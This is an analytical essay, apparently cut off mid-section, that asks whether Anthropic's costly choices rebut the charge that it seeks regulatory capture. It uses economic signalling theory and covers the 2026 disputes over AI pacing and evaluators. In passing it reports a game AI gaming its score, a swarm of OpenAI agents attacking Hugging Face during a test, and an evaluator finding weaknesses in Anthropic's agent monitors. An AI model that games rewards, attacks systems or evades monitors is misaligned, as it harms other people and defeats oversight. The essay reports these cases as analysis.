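# Do Anthropic's costly choices count against the charge of regulatory capture?

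## The accusation, and how a costly signal could test it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a competitor of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) reports that Anthropic's co-founders are former OpenAI staff. They include the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, as well as Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's policy work and once did the same job at OpenAI. The company campaigns for AI safety and for laws that would bind the largest AI developers, including itself.

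Critics call this campaign an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules or regulators that serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Defenders answer that some of Anthropic's choices have lost it government business, customers and political goodwill, and that a company bent on capture would have chosen differently. Judging that answer requires knowing what the critics allege and when accepting a loss is evidence about a firm's motives.

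### The October 2025 post

The best-known version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to an essay that Clark had just shared, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

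*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) began as a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. In it, Clark compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid". Some of his reasons were technical. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, found more signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes behaved as though it knew what it was. In 2016 he and Amodei had written about a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled one high-score barrel, crashing and catching fire, for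 as long as the game ran. Clark thought that a language model pursuing an imperfect measure of helpfulness posed the same problem. He also noted that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

Clark asked mostly for disclosure. He urged the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and to children, and publish details about misaligned systems. He did not ask for licences or for limits on who may train a model. But he also wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a reader who already suspects a strategy of fear can take as support.

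In two sentences, Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking commercial advantage by frightening the public and legislators until the states pass laws, and he names startups as the victims. He doesn't say outright that Anthropic would benefit from those laws, but the word "capture" implies it. Gizmodo made this explicit in its coverage of the post, explaining that in Sacks's view Anthropic poses as the pro-regulation company to win policies that help it and stifle newcomers.

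The accusation came after Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 at the end of September. The law imposes transparency requirements on AI developers and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly; OpenAI said only after it passed that it could "live with it". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard but backed the state bill because federal lawmakers had made no progress. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone in the field.

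The best-known voices on both sides had interests at stake. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei published his own rebuttal a week after the post. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company, pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and argued that Anthropic had deliberately portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". If Anthropic did want the quarrel, the quarrel had some value to the company, and that value has to be set against its losses.

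### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which operates primarily for the industry's benefit, and he rejected the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce in four ways: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and official price-fixing. Stigler thought that established firms would usually prefer entry control to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

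Stigler gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found that they were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best with trains. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but half as much if it served two or more and so competed with the railway between them.

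Stigler's article is only a starting point. Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on it that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they often get favourable terms. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. This pattern fits poorly with Sacks's picture of a large firm using the state against small ones.

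Other rules do burden small firms more, even when they protect the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The Food and Drug Administration requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, and large companies can afford that proof far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. So an AI safety law could be worth having and still benefit Anthropic.

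Recent work on AI governance deals with this overlap by looking at outcomes. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both parts are necessary, so if a company lobbies for a law that turns out to benefit the public, the result is not capture, however selfish the company's reasons. Deciding what the public interest requires is hard. When Wei and colleagues asked 17 sets of interviewees for the proper goals of AI regulation, they collected 14 different goals.

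Sacks accuses Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture, which is a claim about the company's intent. Under the definition, whether that strategy has produced capture depends on whether laws such as SB 53 harm the public. Anthropic's losses can't settle that question, so its costly choices can only be evidence about intent.

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that companies would win weak regulation or none, which is close to the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI already reflected capture. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations made during a debate can be premature, and they doubted the sincerity of some corporate actors who make the accusation when it suits their interests. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before SB 53 and before Sacks entered the White House, so they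 don't show whether Anthropic has behaved differently since. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points the same way about the industry at large. It coded 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. The study counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", but it is descriptive and does not measure how far any firm has succeeded.

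These findings do not clear Anthropic, because a single company can want rules that the rest of its industry resists. Economists have developed theories about why it might.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a burden that it also bears if its competitors bear more of it. In the classic treatment, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Their *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) lists lobbying among the available tactics, since a regulation can be cheap for one firm to satisfy while its competitors' compliance costs rise sharply.

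By their test, the tactic pays if the rule raises the price at which the firm can sell its existing output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 100 units at $8 each and sells them at $10, for a profit of $200. A new rule adds 50 cents to its average cost and much more to the costs of smaller rivals, who cut back production. If the company can now sell its 100 units at $11, its profit rises to $250. If the price rises by only 20 cents, its profit falls to $170. The tactic works better when customers have few alternatives and the rule sharply raises rivals' costs.

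Applied to AI, this means asking whose costs a law raises. A disclosure rule that exempts startups does not directly raise their compliance costs. It does bind the other large developers, but publishing a report adds little to what they already spend (Clark put the industry's 2025 spending on AI training infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars). On its face, then, a law of the kind Clark described is a weak way to raise rivals' costs. The charge is stronger if one expects such laws to become more demanding, or their thresholds to fall, after the first has passed.

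Salop and Scheffman also compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Economists had long doubted that predatory pricing would work, because the firm is certain to lose money at first and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman argued that raising rivals' costs avoids this problem because it requires no sacrifice of profit in the short run. A company that pursues capture in this ordinary way should therefore rarely need to accept large losses. If Anthropic has accepted such losses, they need some explanation, and sincerity is one possibility.

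### When a loss reveals a motive

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper about hiring. In his model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is but can see how much education the applicant has. Education can signal productivity because it is costly, and costs some people more than others.

In his numerical example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and the other has a productivity of 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Education separates the groups only if less productive workers are better off without it (1 > 2 − *y\**) and more productive workers are better off with it (2 − *y\**/2 > 1), so the threshold must be between 1 and 2. At a threshold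 of 1.5, only the more productive workers get the education, because reaching the threshold would leave them with 1.25 and less productive workers with 0.5, compared with 1 for not reaching it. At a threshold of 0.8, both groups reach it, and the employer can't use education to tell them apart.

An act is a costly signal if it reveals something about the actor because someone with other motives would not accept the loss. The loss must be more than the act is worth to an actor with those other motives and less than it is worth to one with the motives the act is meant to show, so a large loss is not enough by itself.

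A company that turns down a contract may lose the same amount of money whatever its motives, but its motives affect what it gains by refusing. A firm that sincerely objects to the work values having refused it, and Spence allowed for this by counting psychic costs along with money. A firm that cares only about favourable rules gains nothing from refusing unless doing so helps it in some other way.

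Spence also noted in a footnote that education might bring returns besides a higher wage, such as status, and wrote that these belong on the benefit side. In his example, keep the threshold at 1.5 and suppose that a diploma also brings anyone who holds it prestige worth 0.6. A less productive worker now gets 2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1 by studying and 1 by not studying. Everyone studies, so a diploma no longer distinguishes the more productive workers. Anthropic's refusals could stop working as signals in the same way if they bring the company a reputation for principle. Each refusal should therefore be judged by its net cost, which is what the company lost minus what it gained, including gains in reputation.

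Two more of Spence's remarks limit how well his model applies to Anthropic. He confined it to people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honest signalling. Anthropic deals repeatedly with the same officials, customers and journalists, so it has reason to build one. He also noted that a characteristic can be informative about one kind of job and useless for another. Similarly, a refusal to help with weapons may distinguish firms with scruples about weapons from those without, but reveal little about why a firm wants disclosure laws.

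The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) brought the idea into AI policy in a report of October 2023. CSET describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. That is a slightly different thing from Spence's diploma, whose holder has paid already. The report distinguishes four mechanisms:

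- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its AI models.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays from the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender commits itself to pay in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can recover the outlay over time, as with investment in more interpretable models.

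Reducible costs are the least persuasive signal from a company suspected of capture, since a schemer can also expect to recover the money. Public commitments are more persuasive when the penalty for breaking them is heavier. One CSET case study covers private companies' releases of language models, including Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. CSET also warns that signals can be costly by accident. Only the cost that the company could foresee when it chose counts as evidence. If a government retaliates far more harshly than anyone expected, the company may lose a great deal from a choice that it expected to cost little.

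### From a refusal to a probability

An act's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the act is under one explanation than under another. Suppose an observer at first thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be seeking capture. Suppose too that a sincere company would turn down a certain contract 80% of the time and a capture-seeker 20% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. If the company refuses, the observer's even odds become 4 to 1, so the observer should put the probability of sincerity at 80%.

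Now suppose the refusal also brings admiring coverage, new customers and eager job applicants, and that these benefits would lead a capture-seeker to refuse 60% of the time. The ratio drops to 80/60, or about 1.33, and the probability of sincerity is 57%. The company has made the same refusal and lost the same contract, but the refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity because of the benefits it brings.

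The conclusion also depends on the starting point. Someone who initially gives sincerity a 20% chance ends at 50% in the version without reputational gains and at 25% in the version with them. Two honest people can therefore see the same refusal and still disagree about sincerity. This is one reason to argue about the ratio, where evidence can help, before arguing about the conclusion.

Anthropic's defenders cite several costly choices, but the likelihood ratios for these choices can be multiplied only if the choices are independent once we know the company's motive. If they were, three refusals with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 64, which would raise even odds of sincerity to a probability above 98%. Often they are not independent. A company that has fallen out with a government may lose a contract, then an agency's custom, then the business of firms that depend on that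 agency, all because of one decision.

Suppose the first refusal made the next two losses nearly certain, with a probability of 95% each for a sincere company and 90% each for a capture-seeker. The combined ratio is then 4 × (95/90) × (95/90), or about 4.5, and the probability of sincerity is 82%. The second and third losses together add two percentage points. The total loss still matters, but it should be counted once, in the ratio for the first refusal, because a capture-seeker that foresaw the later losses would have been less likely to refuse.

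### Short-term and long-term capture

The 20% in the example combines two kinds of capture-seeker who would behave very differently. If Anthropic were pursuing short-term capture, it would want favourable rules from the officials now in power, and a quarrel with the White House would make little sense. If it were pursuing long-term capture, it would accept losses now to shape rules made later, in the states or under another government, and the quarrel might be worth those losses.

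Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sincerity starts with a 50% chance and short-term and long-term capture with 25% each. A sincere company would refuse 80% of the time, a short-term schemer 5% and a long-term schemer 35%, so the two schemers still average 20%. After a refusal, the chance of sincerity again rises to 80%, while short-term capture falls to 2.5% and long-term capture only to 17.5%. If the long-term schemer would refuse as often as a sincere company, the refusal can't distinguish between them, and sincerity stays twice as likely as long-term capture.

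The test doesn't rule out long-term capture, but that strategy looks a good deal like predatory pricing, with guaranteed losses now and what Salop and Scheffman called "speculative and indeterminate" profits later. It therefore lacks the main advantage they saw in raising rivals' costs. Critics who hold this version have to explain how Anthropic expects to recover those losses, and from whom.

Defenders cite choices ranging from the delay of Claude to a confrontation with the Pentagon in early 2026. The think tank CNAS (2026) attributes the confrontation partly to disagreement over the reliability and alignment of military AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk (*The cage without a lock*, 2026), which lets agencies exclude a supplier's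 products from their systems and from contractors' work for them.

| Date | Choice or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Anthropic delays the release of Claude | CSET |
| 2025 | Anthropic opposes a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws | Nolan |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which Anthropic alone among major AI companies had publicly supported | The Decoder |
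| By October 2025 | Amodei calls for stricter controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China | Nolan |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic and the Pentagon clash over military use of AI | CNAS |
| 27 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk and orders federal agencies to stop using its AI | *The cage without a lock* |

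## The critics' reading: the losses fit a long-term strategy

Critics who think Anthropic's losses are part of a long-term strategy have to explain how the company would recover them and who would pay. Their answers became more detailed in 2026, partly because Anthropic's requests also became more detailed. In October 2025 Clark wanted laws that would force AI companies to disclose more. By the end of November 2026 Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop a company from training a model.

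### Sacks turns from motive to effect

On 27 March 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers, returned to the subject on the podcast *All-In*. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative watchdog, he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under such a regime, a company would need federal approval to release a new model or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. Sacks allowed that Anthropic might be acting for ideological reasons and not to freeze out competitors, but he said the policy was still a form of regulatory capture because it would create barriers that newcomers could not cross.

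Sacks's October 2025 post was about intent, but here he set intent aside. Anthropic's losses don't count against this version of the charge, because a sincere company can still lobby for a rule that shuts out newcomers. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, however, Sacks now has to show that the rules would leave the public worse off, which means weighing the barrier to entry against any accidents the rules would prevent.

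His description fitted Clark's speech poorly but fitted what came next much better. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The critics' theory requires this kind of escalation from disclosure to tougher laws. Amodei explained the change differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while legislation moved slowly. Both explanations predict escalating requests, so the escalation isn't evidence for one over the other.

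In a second exchange, in August, the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this nonsense, and Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed it. If Amodei made the remark, it would strengthen the long-term theory a good deal, because a company that expects to dominate the economy can afford large losses now. But Baker's account is secondhand, and he did not name his sources.

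According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies, which build the most capable models, and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks replied that any regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He said models would queue for approval and China would not accept the same constraints. This is a reasonable objection to regulation but a weak argument for capture, because if the exemptions work, the queue would delay Anthropic's own models but not those of exempt startups.

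### The September essay and the cartel argument

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei proposed three steps:

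1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments help, because antitrust law makes some of this coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

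According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked which industry had ever lobbied for its own ruin. The newspaper noted that sceptics could answer him with George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Amodei had given the sceptics some support by writing that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

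Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* developed the point with two historical parallels. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted a plan for trade associations that would keep prices high. The plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, and it influenced the New Deal's National Recovery Administration. Railway cartels lobbied for published rates, which would expose members that undercut the cartel with secret discounts. On this reading, Amodei's evaluators would police a cartel in the same way.

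The magazine also explained how the members would profit. AI companies spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a shared limit on the pace of development would let them all spend less without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them.

In a hypothetical example, two labs share $30 billion in yearly revenue equally and each spends $10 billion on training, so each keeps $5 billion. If both halve their spending and still share the revenue, each keeps $10 billion. If only one halves its spending, it falls behind, its revenue drops to $8 billion, and it keeps $3 billion. Its rival takes the other $22 billion and keeps $12 billion. Both labs gain from an agreement to spend less, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other complied, so they need someone to enforce it.

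A lab that feared catastrophe would want the same enforced agreement, because slowing down alone would cost it money and leave the danger in place. Asking for a binding rule is therefore weak evidence of motive. Slowing down alone is better evidence, because in the example it turns $5 billion into $3 billion. A lab that cared only about profit would slow down alone only if it thought a law would follow.

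The parallels are looser than The American Conservative suggests. Amodei did not propose fixing prices or dividing customers, and any agreement needs verification, including one between nuclear powers. The request for antitrust relief also has a rationale unrelated to Anthropic's finances. Ten months earlier, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from safety cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. But the critics do have a point about Amodei's second step, which goes beyond sharing safety research and includes limits on how fast products improve, one of the main ways AI companies compete.

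The rivals' reaction fits the cartel theory better than the theory that Anthropic alone would gain. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Companies don't usually welcome a rule designed to weaken them. The three men's support also fits genuine shared alarm.

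Cheap foreign competition would be a serious problem for such a cartel. Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download, and Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to the plan, says some run at a thirtieth of the cost of American ones. Customers could switch to them, so Hot Air expects the plan to end with non-Western models shut out of the market. If Anthropic accepted a speed limit at home and left American customers free to use Chinese models, the cartel theory would be hard to defend.

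### Five principles and a fixed cost

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It rests on five principles, which Hot Air summarised in detail:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government can block release, internal use or training.
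- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company admits evaluators from the government or from licensed private bodies, much as banks admit supervisors.
- **A speed limit:** a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
- **Pacing:** a qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without the required protections, even when no disaster is imminent.

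Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he described its costs as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wrote that it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, said the incumbents would write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also complained that Amodei had much to say about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off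 switch.

Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, made the fixed-cost argument most clearly in a Townhall column about the September essay. An audit costs roughly the same regardless of a company's sales, so a large company can absorb the cost but a startup can't. Legal liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. Amodei asked for audits but, according to Erickson, said nothing about product liability. Erickson disclosed that Claude wrote the column and that he made only a few edits, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

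The American Conservative says Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $65 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn relayed. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would have to spend 40% of it on the same contract. A smaller company would presumably need a smaller contract, but the cost is unlikely to shrink in proportion. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* revived a related remark for the AI debate. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded to Congress in 2018 that more rules are easier for a large company to follow.

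How far this supports the charge depends on which companies the rules would cover. Amodei said in November that the regulation Anthropic supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. The main House bill at that point, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its most expensive duty, continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, falls only on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. The small custom models that worry Sacks would be exempt. Anthropic's own draft bill fits Amodei's claim less well. Hot Air points out that it set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California and New York thresholds and about 1% of what today's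 leading models use. That would cover many developers nowhere near the frontier.

Anthropic's position on liability has moved against Erickson's prediction. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI regulation should not weaken existing tort liability and that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits. One would expect a company seeking protection to ask for that shield. Critics can reply that Amodei offered to keep today's liability rules but did not ask for stricter ones. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and a company with a large safety staff and many audits will find it easier than most to show that it took care.

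### Who employs the evaluators?

Anthropic could profit from any rule that relied on friendly evaluators if they judged its rivals more harshly. Sacks made this claim about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, saying it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Hot Air went further and claimed that the outside auditors are independent of Anthropic only on paper.

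METR's own list of publications shows that it has worked with Anthropic. In 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would have had reason to keep those findings quiet, although a company can also benefit from criticism it has invited. The list does not cover funding. The claims about the Open Philanthropy link and the Accenture contract both come from The American Conservative, which opposes the plan, and confirming them would take a grant record and a contract. The magazine also reports that METR claims to take no money from AI companies. The alleged conflict is therefore indirect, through a shared donor and a marriage. Such ties are a good reason for disclosure and recusal, but they don't show that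 METR's judgments favour Anthropic.

If the report is right, the Accenture contract weakens Hot Air's theory of a single network, because Accenture is a global consultancy and not part of the AI safety movement. But an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has an ordinary reason to keep that client happy.

Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* makes a stronger argument about evaluators that doesn't depend on personal ties. Suppose a city requires an inspection for every bridge, only three firms qualify to inspect, and each appointment takes nine months. The shortage would have the effect of a ban. In AI, companies already used to outside evaluators would get through first. The newsletter credits the FRONTIER Act's sponsors with seeing the danger, since the bill has conflict-of-interest rules and requires a yearly government review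 of the evaluator market. If Anthropic lobbied to weaken those provisions, that would be much better evidence of capture than Karnofsky's marriage.

### Three explanations of the losses

Critics can explain Anthropic's losses in three ways that lead to different predictions, though they often switch between them. The company may be accepting losses now to influence later rules, which is long-term capture. It may have wanted favourable treatment from the present government and misjudged how that government would react. Or the losses may have been too small to matter.

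| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in later rules | Anthropic spends money where later rules will be written and seeks terms that weigh more on rivals than on itself | It backs terms that cost it more than its rivals, or keeps paying after the prospect of favourable rules has gone |
| Miscalculation | Anthropic tries to mend the quarrel and avoids similar choices once it knows the price | It makes the same kind of choice again after the penalty |
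| A price too small to matter | Losses stay small beside revenue, and Anthropic gives way when the price rises | It accepts a loss that threatens its growth or its place in the race |

The timing fits the theory that Anthropic's losses were an investment. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political action committee that supports AI restrictions, and Sacks has complained that it hired officials from the Biden administration. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Amodei published his legislative outline before the new Congress had met. But a sincere company would also take its proposals to the people most likely to pass them. The return is also uncertain. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

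Miscalculation may explain some of the early losses, including those from the Pentagon dispute, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's later conduct well. In June, within about a week of Amodei's call for binding regulation, the administration barred the export of Anthropic's newest models on national security grounds, an irony Reason noted. A company that had only misjudged the government would have had good reason to stop asking for federal power over models, but Amodei asked for more in September and again in November. Anthropic may have learned only to ask for rules that leave a hostile official less discretion. Cato cites Anthropic's draft bill as an attempt at a clear-cut trigger for government action, set at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage.

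The claim that Anthropic's losses were small has better support. Its revenue in August was running at more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, so the quarrel plainly did not stop its growth. Its limits on itself are also milder than those it wants in law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to CNBC figures cited in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*. Investors apparently did not expect the delay and the proposed speed limit to do the company much harm, though a single day's trading has many causes.

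This theory looks stronger in hindsight, however. Seven-fold growth means that revenue was running at no more than about $9 billion a year when 2026 began, and a loss that looks trivial beside $65 billion looked larger then. Only the loss that Anthropic could foresee is evidence of its motives. Amodei also described the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, at least one of the choices was a real sacrifice.

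### A theory that can absorb any loss

Each of these explanations could turn out to be wrong, but a critic who is free to switch between them can account for any loss. A large loss with good prospects of a return counts as an investment, a large loss with poor prospects as a mistake, and a small loss as trivial. Nothing Anthropic did could then be evidence against capture, and for the same reason nothing it did could be evidence for it.

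Suppose a critic holds that a company seeking regulatory capture would quarrel with the White House 80% of the time, exactly as often as a sincere company. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the quarrel doesn't change the odds that Anthropic is seeking capture. But the critic must also accept that both kinds of company would stay on good terms with the White House 20% of the time, so friendly relations with Trump wouldn't have changed the odds either. A critic who would have called good relations short-term capture and now calls the quarrel long-term capture isn't using the quarrel as evidence, because either outcome would have led to the same conclusion.

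Critics also disagree about Anthropic's position in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race that it wants to slow. One critic on X, whom Hot Air quotes, says Anthropic is behind and wants the law to make its competitors wait. The American Conservative says the AI companies lose money and want to spend less. Any one of these critics may be right, but a reader who adds their arguments together is treating Anthropic as both ahead and behind.

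Sacks avoids this problem by dropping the claim about motive, as he did in March, but that leaves the word "strategy" in his original post without support.

Critics could make a stronger case by predicting which terms Anthropic will favor in AI rules than by arguing about its losses. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers made money from the bans, and Baptists supported them on moral grounds. The American Conservative uses the phrase for an alliance between reformers and firms, but one company can have both motives. Karpf argues that Amodei should not set the pace even if his concern is genuine. A critic can likewise accept that Anthropic believes in the danger and still predict that, among rules that would reduce it equally well, the company will back the one that suits it best.

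This narrower claim is compatible with real sacrifices, and it could prove wrong. If it is right, Anthropic will resist strict liability, prefer low thresholds that spread the burden to smaller firms, and want a say in who evaluates it. The record so far is mixed. Amodei's refusal of a liability shield counts against the claim, and the 10^25 threshold in the draft bill counts for it. Safety advocates have supplied more support for the claim than Sacks has, though they reject his politics. They attacked the same draft as too weak, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). AI safety experts told Common Dreams that the November proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Mowshowitz writes that the labs are giving embedded evaluators less than the employee-like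 access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

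## The defenders' reading, and whether sincerity answers the charge

Defenders also rely on a prediction about how a company seeking regulatory capture would have behaved in Donald Trump's Washington. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch article from October 2025, made it in passing, saying that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. The reporter had heard Clark's speech at The Curve and thought it was a genuine account of his doubts about his own products. The reporter could have misjudged Clark, but anyone can compare the prediction with what Anthropic and its rivals did.

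### What a capture-seeker needs from officials

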